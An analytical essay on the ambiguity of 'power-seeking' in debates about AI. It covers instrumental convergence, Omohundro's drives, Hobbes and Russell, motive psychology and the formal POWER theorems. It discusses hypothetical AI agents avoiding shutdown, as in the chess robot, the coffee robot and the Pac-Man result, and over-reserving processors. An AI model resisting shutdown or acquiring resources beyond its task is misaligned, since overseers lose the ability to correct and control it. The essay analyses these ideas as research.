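# Wanting Power and Seeking Power: An Ambiguity in Comparisons of Humans and AI

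## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether advanced AI systems would seek power. Some say that machines have no lust for power, because that lust belongs to animals that evolved to compete with one another. Others say that machines don't need that lust to seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal they might have.

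These two statements don't contradict each other, which is odd for a disagreement that has run for well over a decade. Part of the trouble is the vocabulary. In April 2026 the author of Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) wondered whether a machine can "crave power", and asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, whether the language model Claude has a survival instinct. Hinton replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will work out that it must survive in order to do what people asked of it. So the question was about an instinct and the answer was about planning. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected that people don't behave like that: someone sent to get a cup of coffee does not start by gathering up the world's resources. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist,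 talked about something else again, namely what it would take for a machine to care whether it goes on existing. (His answer was something like a living body, which falls apart unless its own activity keeps it going.)

### Equivocation, and three senses of "power-seeking"

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion seems to follow when it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a stock example: death is the end of life; the end of life is happiness; therefore death is happiness. In the first premise "end" means the point at which something stops, and in the second it means a purpose. Each premise is acceptable on its own, but the conclusion follows only if "end" means the same thing in both.

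Nobody is fooled by that argument, because its conclusion is absurd. Equivocation is much harder to notice when the two meanings are close and the listener already half believes the conclusion, as with "power-seeking."

Take an AI agent, meaning a system that pursues an objective by taking actions with some independence. In a common design, which the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a person states the objective in ordinary language, a language model draws up a plan, and software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. Suppose that a company asks such an agent for a sales forecast. The job needs four processors. The agent reserves forty on the company's cloud account. Has it sought power? That could mean any of these:

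- The agent has a felt desire for power, a conscious wish for power, status or dominance of the kind that people report, and it wants the forty processors much as an ambitious official wants a bigger department.
- The agent's choice fits an option-keeping tendency, the formal result that, for most goals in certain environments, the best course of action keeps more future possibilities open, as spare processors might do here.
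- The agent's holdings are an observed accumulation, a measurable gain in resources, access or control, whatever caused it: the usage log lists forty processors where the job called for four.

Each would require different evidence. To establish a felt desire, someone would have to show that the agent has experiences and that this desire is one of them. The evidence for the option-keeping tendency is mathematical. Researchers have proved several "power-seeking theorems" about it, none of which requires looking inside any particular machine. Opening the log is enough to confirm the accumulation of those forty processors, which could have resulted from a mistyped number in a configuration file.

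This case shows how someone could equivocate on "seeking power". Suppose one person reads the log, says that the agent is seeking power, and concludes that it craves control. Another points out that software craves nothing, says that the agent is therefore not seeking power, and concludes that the log will never show more processors than the job needs. The first person has shifted the phrase's meaning from behavior to desire, and the second has done the reverse.

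### Final and instrumental goals

The reply that machines "need no lust for power" rests on an old distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. If the forecasting agent's final goal is the forecast, then acquiring processors is an instrumental goal, and the agent would have no reason to pursue it if it stopped valuing the forecast.

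A person can value the same kind of object for itself, as a collector values a rare coin, or for what it brings, as a shopper values the coins in her purse. People often value things in both ways, including their own survival. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that humans often seem to place some final value on staying alive, whereas designers could build an artificial agent that places none on it. Under a fairly wide range of conditions, that agent would still have an instrumental reason to stay in operation, since it could then do more to achieve its goal. People also value wealth in both ways. They gather far more than they need to live on, and Bostrom says much of that is for status, mates, friends and influence.

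"Goal" in this literature doesn't imply feeling. Bostrom opens his paper by warning against reading human motives into machines, as people do when they say that a car didn't want to start. He allows that a highly intelligent system might have nothing that clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires, and that its makers could still give it any final goal they liked. Writers who expect machines to gather resources and writers who think this worry projects human psychology onto machines can therefore both start from Bostrom's warning.

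### Intelligence does not fix goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that in principle an agent with nearly any level of intelligence could have nearly any final goal. If so, a very intelligent machine need not outgrow a silly goal or come to share the ambitions of intelligent people. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and the thesis can be pictured as a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point stands for a possible agent.

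Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not wisdom or good taste, which makes the thesis less strange. A machine could be far better than any human at all three skills and use them only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi forever. Bostrom grants some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it doesn't settle how hard it would be for engineers to give a machine the goal they intend.

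The sceptics largely accept this. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that "being smart is not the same as wanting something," and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that intelligence supplies the means to a goal and never the goal itself. The sceptics conclude that a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone, while Bostrom concludes that people cannot count on one to be benevolent, or curious, or content with little.

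### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom thinks there are at least three ways to predict a machine's behaviour, even if its final goal could be almost anything. Designers who succeed in giving a machine a particular goal can expect it to pursue that goal. A machine that reproduces a particular human brain might inherit that person's motives. And someone who knows almost nothing about the machine's final goal can still ask which instrumental goals would serve nearly all the final goals it might have.

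Instrumental convergence is the thesis that this last method works. On Bostrom's account, several things would raise an agent's chances of success in most situations and with most final goals, which makes it likely that many intelligent agents will go after them. Bostrom makes two claims here and infers the second from the first. The first, which this report calls the usefulness claim, is that certain things, including power, would help to achieve most goals. The second, the pursuit claim, is that many capable agents will therefore pursue those things.

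In the forecasting case, the usefulness claim is that spare processors would help the agent. It could finish sooner, rerun the numbers as a check, and keep working if a machine failed. The processors would help in much the same way if the company had asked it to translate contracts instead. The pursuit claim is that many capable agents in that position will reserve the processors.

Bostrom discusses computing power directly, though on a larger scale. More of it would let a superintelligence, a machine that reasons far better than humans, run faster and for longer, and find better ways to use what it already has. He applies this even to a machine with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the machine has no better use for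 its time and gives up nothing it cares about to get the resources, it has a reason to keep checking and to keep acquiring what the checks require. But Bostrom says that an agent may find extra resources not worth acquiring if it lacks the technology to get them easily or to use them, and that one that arrives late may find that rivals have already taken them.

He lists five things that many agents would have reason to pursue: their own survival, the preservation of their present final goals, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. Power is not a separate item on the list. The early papers make little explicit use of the concept, as Tarsney notes, and later researchers proposed power itself as a candidate. Tarsney thinks that many if not all of the usual items count as power-seeking, because each leaves an agent better able to achieve whatever its goals are. "Power" in this usage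 means something close to ability, and an agent alone on an empty planet could have a great deal of it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has the same thin notion in mind when he insists, in a remark that *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes, that a machine built only to fetch coffee needs "no desire for power" to have a reason to disable someone who might switch it off.

### Omohundro's "drives"

The idea is older than Bostrom's name for it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", including drives to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which allows for prevention. A designer might try to counteract the forecasting agent's tendency to over-reserve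 by adding a penalty for every idle processor, though Omohundro thinks such systems need careful design.

His own illustration was a chess-playing robot, which he described at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the robot chooses actions by ranking outcomes according to how much chess they contain. Its programmers did not give it a fear of death or a desire for property. But if someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so it ranks being off very low and acts to prevent it. It also seeks resources, because they allow it to play more or better chess.

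Omohundro's language in the talk, however, could easily give a listener the impression of a creature with appetites. He called the tendencies "analogous to human drives", and in psychology a "drive" is an aroused state that a bodily imbalance sets off, as lack of food sets off hunger. He also said that the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", and he spoke throughout of what the systems will "want". At one point he imagined designers who make a machine feel nauseous at the thought of rewriting its own code, and predicted that the machine would treat the nausea as one more obstacle to work around.

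Bostrom adopted the idea but avoided the word "drive." In a footnote he grants that "AI drive" is short and evocative, but objects that it suggests a felt tug that people sometimes resist by willpower. He notes that nobody would normally say a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, even though filing helps people with very different aims in life by keeping them out of trouble that would interfere with most of those aims.

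## Power as something wanted

People do, in an ordinary sense, want to file their tax returns, even if they feel no drive to. They hunt for the form, set aside an evening and get annoyed when the website is down. "Desire for power" is loose in the same way. It can refer to a felt desire, the conscious wish that people report, or to either of these:

- An intrinsic desire for power is wanting power for its own sake, whether or not the person feels the wanting.
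- An instrumental desire for power is an inner state that steers someone towards power because power serves another goal, again whether or not the person feels it.

A desire for power is felt if the person consciously experiences it. It is intrinsic if the person wants power for its own sake and instrumental if they want it as a means to something else, much like Bostrom's distinction between final and instrumental goals. A single desire can therefore be both felt and instrumental. For example, a mother whose child is ill may consciously long for authority over the hospital, then lose all interest in it once the child recovers.

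### What makes a state a desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup. If she can't, she will feel the urge for one, find the thought of tea pleasant, keep coming back to it, and think that tea would be a good idea. Nora has all of these dispositions together, and philosophers disagree about which of them makes her state a desire.

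The most widely held theory defines desire in terms of action. In its more careful form, a creature desires something if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring that thing about. On this view, Nora's urges and pleasant thoughts are common side effects of desire. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, an entry in another philosophical encyclopedia, describes this type of account as identifying desire by its role, together with belief, in producing action, rather than by any particular feeling.

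Others think that this leaves out the main thing. On a pleasure-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in seeming to have it and displeasure in seeming to lack it. The philosopher Galen Strawson defends this view partly because he thinks that wanting anything at all requires consciousness. Timothy Schroeder goes the other way and identifies desires with a form of unconscious learning from reward, which commits him to saying that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires. (As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes, that is likely to sound outlandish.)

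So whether something without experiences could want power depends partly on which theory of desire is right. The definitions above fit the action-based theory because they allow intrinsic and instrumental desires to be unfelt. A reader who agrees with Strawson may prefer to call the unfelt ones "motives" or "goals," but the same distinctions would apply.

The action-based theory faces a well-known difficulty. The philosopher Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and who becomes so nervous that she serves in just that way. She is disposed to do what she believes will cause a double fault, but she doesn't want one. Similarly, a manager might know that his boss gives him more staff whenever he complains about his workload, but be too anxious to stop complaining. He foresees that his complaints will make his department grow,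 though he would much rather it didn't. Some philosophers deal with such cases by requiring that a desire have the function of producing the action. Even without that requirement, a regular and foreseen gain in power isn't enough to show that somebody wanted it.

### How the three come apart

A desire is intrinsic if a person wants the thing at least partly for itself, and it can be instrumental at the same time, as the wish to survive often is. Either kind can also occur alone. A retired general may enjoy command without having any further use for it, while the mother in the hospital wants authority only for what she can do with it.

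An instrumental desire can also arise without any feeling. Someone who wants one thing and works out, consciously or not, that a second thing would make it more likely will come to want the second thing too, at least if she is rational. The new desire is stronger the more she wants the original goal and the more useful the means appears. A newspaper editor who cares about getting the paper out on time might start sitting in on budget meetings, and later approving the budgets, without ever feeling a wish to control money.

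Intrinsic desires can also be inactive. Someone might want to matter to her colleagues for its own sake and not realize it until a junior colleague chairs the meeting. Philosophers call a desire "standing" while it plays no part in what a person is thinking or doing. A desire can even affect what a person does without her knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose desire for a new inkstand makes him clumsy enough to break the old one, without affecting his thoughts or feelings.

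Feeling without the other two is harder to find, and whether it counts as desire depends on the theory. Someone may enjoy daydreaming about ruling the Roman Empire. An action-based theorist can say that this is a wish, not a desire, because nothing he could do would bring it about, while a pleasure-based theorist would say that he wants to rule Rome for its own sake.

Wanting something as a way of having power is easy to mistake for wanting it as a means to power. If someone wants power for its own sake and runs for mayor, being mayor would itself be a way of having power, rather than a means of getting it later. Philosophers call her desire for the office a realizer desire. Another candidate may want the same office in order to fix the drains, and the two could run identical campaigns.

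### Hobbes on securing what one has

In a passage from *Leviathan* reprinted in *Hobbes on Power*, the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defines a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good." Anyone who wants to obtain something in the future therefore has some reason to want power.

Hobbes's most famous line on the subject, in chapter 11 of the same book, *Of the Difference of Manners*, attributes to people in general "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death." He explains in the next sentence that a man may seek more power because he can't otherwise be sure of keeping what he has, even if he doesn't hope for more intense pleasure and could live with moderate power. People want to go on satisfying their desires in the future, and the power they hold today doesn't guarantee that. Kings, who have the most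 power, work to secure it by laws at home and wars abroad.

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes explains why the power a person has today guarantees so little. Suppose a farmer holds good land in a place without government. People are close enough to equal that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting or by joining forces, so his neighbours have some hope of taking the land. Whoever drives him out will face the same danger from the next group of neighbours. The farmer knows he could be attacked, so his most reasonable protection is to strike first and master as many people as he can, until he sees no power left that could threaten him.

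Hobbes then adds that some people enjoy contemplating their own power in acts of conquest, which they pursue further than their security requires. Others "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds," but they could not hold out for long against the conquerors by defence alone, so they have to expand too. A few people with an intrinsic desire for power can therefore give everyone else an instrumental one, and an observer who looked only at the size of their armies would have trouble telling the two groups apart.

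The argument, however, applies only where there are rivals of roughly equal strength and nobody is strong enough to keep the peace. Hobbes says in chapter 11 that the desire for ease and the fear of death and wounds dispose people to obey a common power. The same wish to live well that makes the farmer arm himself where there is no law gives him a reason to submit to a ruler where there is some prospect of law. So the wish for power is less widespread than the phrase "general inclination of all mankind" suggests, at least if power means command over other people.

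### Russell on loving power and using it

In *Power* (1938), Bertrand Russell distinguishes two motives that "love of power" covers. He first gives the phrase a very wide sense, "the desire to be able to produce intended effects upon the outer world." He argues that anyone with a desire he can't satisfy at once also wants the ability to satisfy it. Someone who loves his neighbour, for example, will want the power to make him happy. Russell concludes that condemning all love of power would mean condemning love of one's neighbour.

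In this sense nearly everyone loves power, but to infer that nearly everyone wants to dominate would be an equivocation. Russell blocks this inference by distinguishing power as a means from power as an end. Someone who wants power as a means first has some other desire, and then wants a position from which to achieve it. Someone who wants power as an end chooses objectives by how likely they are to be attained. In his example, one politician enters public life to get certain measures enacted, while another wants personal success and adopts whatever programme looks likely to bring it.

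This suggests a test that doesn't depend on what either politician feels. When the measures become unpopular, the first should keep supporting them even if it puts his seat at risk, while the second should drop them to stay in office. The test is rough, since a sincere reformer may also drop one measure to save five others. But what a politician gives up when power and the cause conflict is more informative than how much power he has.

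Russell also thought that people often come to want power as an end. Once individuals and communities are sure of moderate comfort, he argues elsewhere in the book, they will pursue power rather than wealth, and may seek wealth only as a means to power. Hobbes's farmer, who wants power in order to live comfortably, and Russell's comfortable man, who wants money in order to have power, would both show up in the records as getting richer.

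### Measuring the power motive

Hobbes and Russell argued from general observation. Psychologists have tried to measure how much individuals want power, mainly in two ways.

Psychologists measure the desire for power in two ways. One is a questionnaire on which people rate how well statements describe them. This measures an explicit, or self-attributed, motive, and is the closest this research comes to asking people whether they feel a desire for power. The other method goes back to the American psychologist David McClelland, who doubted that people have reliable insight into their own motives. In the Picture Story Exercise, researchers show people pictures of social situations, such as two colleagues in an office, and ask them to write an imaginative story about each. Trained coders then score the stories for imagery related to power, achievement or affiliation. McClelland's colleague David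 Winter developed much of the scoring for power. The coding systems come from experiments in which researchers aroused a motive in people and looked at how their stories changed.

The score is supposed to reflect an implicit motive, a disposition to seek certain rewards without being aware of it. For power, the reward is the pleasure of having an impact on others. McClelland held that implicit and self-attributed motives belong to separate systems, one driven by emotion and the other tied to a person's self-image. If he was right, scores from the stories should correlate only weakly with scores from the questionnaires.

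Implicit and explicit measures of the same motive hardly agree. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, gathered 56 independent samples, totaling 6,151 people, in which researchers had used both kinds of measure. For the main calculation they left out two samples whose original reports had given only selected results, leaving 54 samples and 5,884 people. Across all three motives, the correlation between implicit and explicit scores was 0.130 after correction for measurement error. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that one gives no linear guide to the other.) For power it was 0.038, from 20 samples with 2,282 people, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.055 to 0.131.

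Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For power, this is about 0.14 percent, and it would be less than 2 percent even at the top of the interval. We therefore can predict almost nothing about how much power imagery someone will put in her stories from whether she describes herself as keen on power.

These results don't show that people are especially blind to their wish for power, or especially inclined to hide it. Köllner and Schultheiss predicted a lower figure for power because they thought people consider it less respectable than achievement or friendship and may play it down on a questionnaire. But the intervals for the three motives overlap, and the researchers decline to conclude that power differs from the others.

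There are other reasons for caution. The participants were students in 47 of the 56 samples, and the search ended in April 2009. The uncorrected correlations ranged from −0.21 to 0.61 across samples, and sampling error explained well under half of the variation. A sceptic would worry most about the correction for measurement error. For the stories, it was based on agreement between coders, but two coders can agree perfectly about a story that reveals little about its writer. If the stories are a noisy measure of motive, the true correlation could be higher than 0.038. A low correlation with questionnaires can't by itself show that the stories measure something real.

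Smaller studies have produced results similar to those of the meta-analysis. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments*, a reanalysis of three studies with 309 participants in the United States and Germany, found mostly low and non-significant correlations between implicit motives and either self-descriptions or personal goals. People's goals did correspond to their self-descriptions. Some researchers also disagree about which tests count as implicit. In *Discrepancies Between Explicit Feelings of Power and Implicit Power Motives*, Schultheiss (2021) objects to a test in which people see ambiguous pictures but then mark ready-made statements as true or false, and argues that it measures something close to self-report.

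If the picture-story method works even moderately well, a person's stated wish for power can be quite different from the motive that guides her behaviour. The motive still involves feeling, since McClelland's followers define it by a capacity for pleasure. Someone might enjoy the meetings she dominates, keep arranging more of them, and sincerely deny that she wants to dominate anyone.

### Why people want status

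When biologists ask why an animal does something, they may be asking about either of two kinds of cause. A proximate cause is a mechanism at work in the animal now. For example, a songbird flies south in September because the days are getting shorter and the change makes it restless. An ultimate cause is the reason natural selection favoured that mechanism. Birds that stayed behind tended to starve, so today's birds descend mostly from the ones that left. Neither explanation requires the bird to have any beliefs about winter.

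The status drive, the evolved human motive to gain rank or esteem, is the motive that sceptics say AI lacks. It has both ultimate and proximate causes. The usual ultimate explanation is that people who gained higher rank, whether by intimidation or by earning respect, tended to leave more descendants. The proximate causes include the pleasure of praise, the pain of being insulted, and a habit of noticing who outranks whom.

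People don't calculate the reproductive value of status before they pursue it. A man who has had a vasectomy can still want a promotion. A participant in the online discussion *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* suggests that the drive may be far removed from its original use when people argue on internet forums, get very good at an obscure hobby, or play the hero in a computer game.

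So status can be a means to reproduction in evolutionary history without being a means to anything in a person's own mind. The word "means" makes this easy to miss. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* writes that dominant behaviour among animals is often a means to an end, such as the best mates or the largest share of food. That description fits both animals that want dominance for the sake of something else and animals that want it for itself. A dog that drives another dog from a bowl presumably wants the food, so its desire for dominance is instrumental. A stag that fights for rank may want nothing beyond winning, even if stags fight because winners fathered more calves.

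People disagree about whether humans want status for its own sake. In the discussion about evolution and status, one participant reports Jacob Cannell's suggestion that status stands in for influence over the future and is not a basic drive. On this view, people care about esteem because it tends to bring influence, which would make the status drive look rather like an instrumental desire that people have without having reasoned their way to it. Another participant disagrees and thinks the genome builds a status drive into the brain, stronger in some people than in others, on top of whatever people learn during their lives.

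Fame after death is an awkward case for Cannell because the dead can't use it. Hobbes noticed that people want it anyway, and explained that they enjoy imagining it now and think of the benefit to their descendants. This looks like wanting esteem at least partly for itself, although a habit of seeking influence could also lead people to want fame they will never be able to use.

### Three hard cases

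A clerk might crave power without ever seeking it. He lies awake imagining himself in charge of the ministry but has never applied for a promotion, so staffing figures would show no trace of his desire. He certainly feels it, but whether it is more than a feeling depends on what he would do if somebody offered him the ministry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who craves a mango and isn't willing to go shopping for one, but would get one if it were more convenient. If the clerk would accept the offer, he is in her position, with a real desire that timidity or comfort outweighs. If he would refuse, an action-based theorist will call his craving a wish, while a pleasure-based theorist will say that he still wants power.

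Suppose a public health official dislikes power, and hates it when people defer to her, but gathers power to fight yellow fever. She takes over the laboratory because it is slow, then the port inspections because infected ships get through, then the budget for both. She has an instrumental desire for power but no intrinsic one, and she longs only for an end to the fever. Hobbes's argument applies to her too. If rivals could cut her budget next year, she has a reason to seek more authority than the present outbreak requires. A colleague worried about her growing authority should ask what she will do with the port inspections once the fever has gone, since knowing that she takes no pleasure in power would not help him.

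A commenter on *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, who says they have been chief executive of several companies, reports never having wanted to "dominate" anyone. They wanted to do a good job and reach the goals promised to shareholders. The commenter thinks that most people lack a dominance instinct and seek money and power mainly for other ends. Other writers disagree. *Three Notions of "Power"*, for example, says that humans have a strong built-in instinct for dominance, as many animals do.

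Taken at face value, the executive resembles the health official, with shareholders in place of patients. But the commenter lists impressing the neighbours and being admired among the other ends that people pursue through power, and those are the aims of the status drive. A person can have no wish to dominate and still want rank or esteem for its own sake.

The executive's account is also a self-report, and the meta-analysis gives little reason to treat self-reports as a guide to implicit motives. But it gives no reason to think that the executive secretly loves power either. Russell's test would help more than further introspection. At some point in several companies, the chief executive probably faced a decision that would have served the shareholders but reduced the executive's own control. What the executive did then would be better evidence.

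## Power as options kept open

Researchers can study the tendency to keep options open without settling what the chief executive, or anyone else, wanted. They work out which action would be best in a particular situation for each goal an agent might have, then count how many goals each action is best for.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to a garden that it can never leave. The right door leads to a hall, from which it can enter either a library or a workshop, and it can't leave those either. Each of the three final places has a reward drawn independently and uniformly at random from 0 to 1. The agent sees the rewards and cares only about the one where it ends up.

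Going left gets it the garden's reward, which averages 1/2, while going right lets it pick the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. (The chance that both rewards fall below x is x², which gives the larger one an average of 2/3.) Going right is also the better choice two times in three, because each of the three places is equally likely to have the highest reward and two of them are on the right.

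One figure of 2/3 measures how well the agent does on average after going right, and the other measures how often going right is best. They would differ if the left door led to a choice of two gardens. The agent would still average 2/3 after going right, but going right would be best only half the time.

### Markov decision processes

The corridor is a small Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions. The model lists the states the agent can be in, the actions open to it in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a state could be everything on the screen at one moment. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

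A reward function represents a goal by attaching a number to each state. The agent collects that number for every step it spends there. Later rewards may count for less than earlier ones, at a discount rate written γ (gamma). At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 percent of its size and a reward two steps away for 81 percent. An agent is very patient when γ is close to 1, and gives little weight to rewards beyond the next step when γ is close to 0.

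A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. An optimal policy for a given reward function maximizes discounted reward.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) used this model to work out when optimal policies favour power. They wrote the paper partly to answer the charge of anthropomorphism, for which they cite LeCun and Zador, Pinker and Mitchell. They wanted to see whether they could derive a tendency to seek power from the structure of an agent's environment, without assuming anything about the agent's psychology.

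### The POWER formula

The paper uses "power" in the thin sense of an ability to achieve a range of goals, so someone in handcuffs has little of it. To put a number on this, Turner and colleagues ask how well an agent could do from a given state, on average, over many reward functions. In slightly simplified notation:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(R, s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in, and γ is its discount rate.
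- R is a reward function, which represents one possible goal, and R(s) is the reward for the present state.
- V(R, s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an agent would collect from s onwards if it followed an optimal policy for R.
- Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, since the agent is already there and can't do anything about it.
- E is the average over reward functions, weighted by a probability distribution that the researcher chooses.
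- (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into an average per step. The weights on future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the inverse cancels them.

The paper calculates POWER for three states, again giving each an independent reward between 0 and 1. One state is a dead end, where the agent collects the same reward forever whatever its goal, so that state's POWER is 1/2.

In another state, the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It settles in whichever state has the higher reward, and its POWER is 2/3.

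The remaining state also has a neighbour, but an agent that steps into it has to come straight back. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only on every other step. On odd-numbered steps, then, the agent gets the better of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. On even-numbered steps it is back where it started, and the reward there averages 1/2. Each even-numbered step counts for γ times as much as the step before it, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.9 this is (0.667 + 0.45)/1.9, or about 0.59.

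This last state shows that POWER depends on how patient the agent is. As γ falls towards 0, the formula approaches 2/3, because an agent that cares only about the next step doesn't mind having to come back. As γ rises towards 1, the formula approaches 7/12, or about 0.58. For any γ between 0 and 1, the state gives the agent more POWER than the dead end and less than the state whose neighbour it can stay in.

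### When an action seeks power

In the paper's definition, one action seeks more POWER than another if the states it could lead to have, on average, at least as much POWER as the states the other could lead to. Power-seeking is therefore always relative to an alternative. In the corridor, going right seeks more POWER than going left because the hall offers a choice and the garden doesn't.

The agent can seek POWER with one action and give it up with the next, as it does if it goes right and then shuts itself in the library. A saver who puts money aside for years and then spends it all on a house does much the same.

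POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions that the researcher chooses. If every reward function in that distribution gave reward only in the garden, the garden would have the highest POWER of any state. So without a neutral way to count reward functions, whether power-seeking is optimal for "most reward functions" would depend on the researcher's choice.

Turner and colleagues count the rearrangements of a reward function, which are all the ways of assigning its numbers to states. If the three final places in the corridor example have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign these rewards, ignoring the corridor and the hall. The garden gets the 10 in two of the six, and the library or the workshop gets it in the other four, so going right is best in four. "Most" means that, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the one action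 as favour the other.

This claim is strong in one respect, because it holds for every starting set of numbers and doesn't rely on uniform draws. But it gives all rearrangements equal weight, while engineers prefer some to others. If a company builds a machine that earns its highest reward for stopping on command, it doesn't help to know that other arrangements of the same numbers would have made the machine carry on. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some rearrangements are likelier in practice than others. They add that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The counting argument doesn't show this, though it may well be true.

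### The symmetry the theorem needs

The count favours the right door because of a symmetry. Whenever the garden has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the library's makes going right best. Each arrangement that favours left is matched in this way with a different one that favours right, so at least as many arrangements favour right as left.

The general theorem requires the same kind of pairing. It must be possible to relabel the states, by swapping them in pairs, so that every course the future could take after one action becomes a course it could take after the other. In the paper's terms, the larger set of options must "contain a copy" of the smaller one. If the larger set also includes another option that is best for some reward function, the tendency favors only the action that leads to the larger set.

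One version of the theorem holds at every discount rate, but it requires the copy to match step by step, and according to the paper, few environments satisfy this. Even the corridor doesn't, because the garden is one step away and the library is two. Another version covers agents that care only about their average reward over the very long run, which corresponds to γ = 1. Arrival time doesn't affect that average, so the theorem needs a match only between the states, or cycles of states, where the agent could end up, and the corridor meets this condition.

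The paper's best-known result comes from the long-run version. Being switched off is a state the agent can't leave. If an agent that stays on could settle into several other states, most rearrangements of any reward function give one of those states a higher reward than being off, so most make it optimal to avoid being switched off. In one Pac-Man position, a ghost kills the player immediately if they go left, while the other directions lead to thousands of different long-run outcomes. Most ways of rewarding these outcomes make staying alive optimal, even though hardly any resemble the game's actual score.

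The theorem covers where optimal agents tend to end up, but not the route they take. A robot in a large room will tend not to stay forever on one particular floor tile, but it may well pass over it. Shutdown is different because an agent that enters the off state can't leave, so an agent that ends up elsewhere must never have entered it.

The result also depends on how the modeller describes the states. Suppose a robot can end up powered down in any of three positions, or still on in either of two states. If the modeller records "off" as one state, there are three final states, and staying on is best for two in three goals. If the modeller records the three positions separately, there are five final states, and powering down is best for three in five goals. The theorem takes the description as given, but which one is right depends on whether the robot's position when off could plausibly matter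 to its goal.

In many real choices, neither set of options contains a copy of the other, so the theorem doesn't apply. Tarsney, using his own definition of power, finds a similar limit. In many possible situations, an agent's options can't be ranked by power, so instrumental convergence doesn't help predict what the agent will do. He thinks predictions are more likely to succeed where an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

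### A theorem with no mind in it

These definitions use states of the environment, actions, probabilities and numbers, and none of them refers to a feeling, a belief or any other inner state. POWER is a property of a state of the environment, relative to a discount rate and a distribution of reward functions, so it is the same whether the action is determined by a person, a robot or a coin toss.

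So an agent that picks the right-hand door by tossing a coin has taken the action that seeks more POWER, and an agent that wants power but goes left by mistake has not. Turner and colleagues even suggest that optimal policies in a room with a vase will tend not to smash it straight away, because the damage can't be undone and would leave the agent with fewer options, though people wouldn't normally describe leaving a vase alone as seeking power.

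This is a good answer to one form of the charge of anthropomorphism. Someone who expects an optimal agent to avoid being switched off can point to the count of rearrangements, without imagining that the agent fears death. But the count measures how many goals favour one action over another, which leaves open whether machines have any lust for power. The paper's title makes this easy to miss, since a reader who knows only that optimal policies "tend to seek power" could take that as a discovery about what machines want.

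Turner and colleagues also don't prove that optimal agents accumulate resources, though they conjecture that patient ones would, at the expense of other agents.

### Trade school and college

Even if power means the ability to achieve many goals, Appendix B of the paper shows that power-seeking isn't trivially best for many goals.

Turner explained the point with an example about careers. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. After trade school, the student can still go to college. Suppose that only the careers carry rewards, that each is equally likely to be the best, and that the student is patient but would rather not waste time.

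Trade school leaves all three careers open, and the best of three random rewards averages 3/4. College leaves two open, and the best of two averages 2/3. So a student who goes to trade school seeks more POWER. But for two-thirds of goals, the student's best career is one that requires college. Going straight to college is then the best choice, even though it gives the student less POWER, because trade school would only delay that career.

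In the Appendix B environment, one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and has a one-third chance of being optimal, while the other leads to a state with POWER of 2/3 and has a two-thirds chance. The action that leads to more POWER is therefore less likely to be optimal, which couldn't happen if "seeks power" simply meant "does what is best for most goals."

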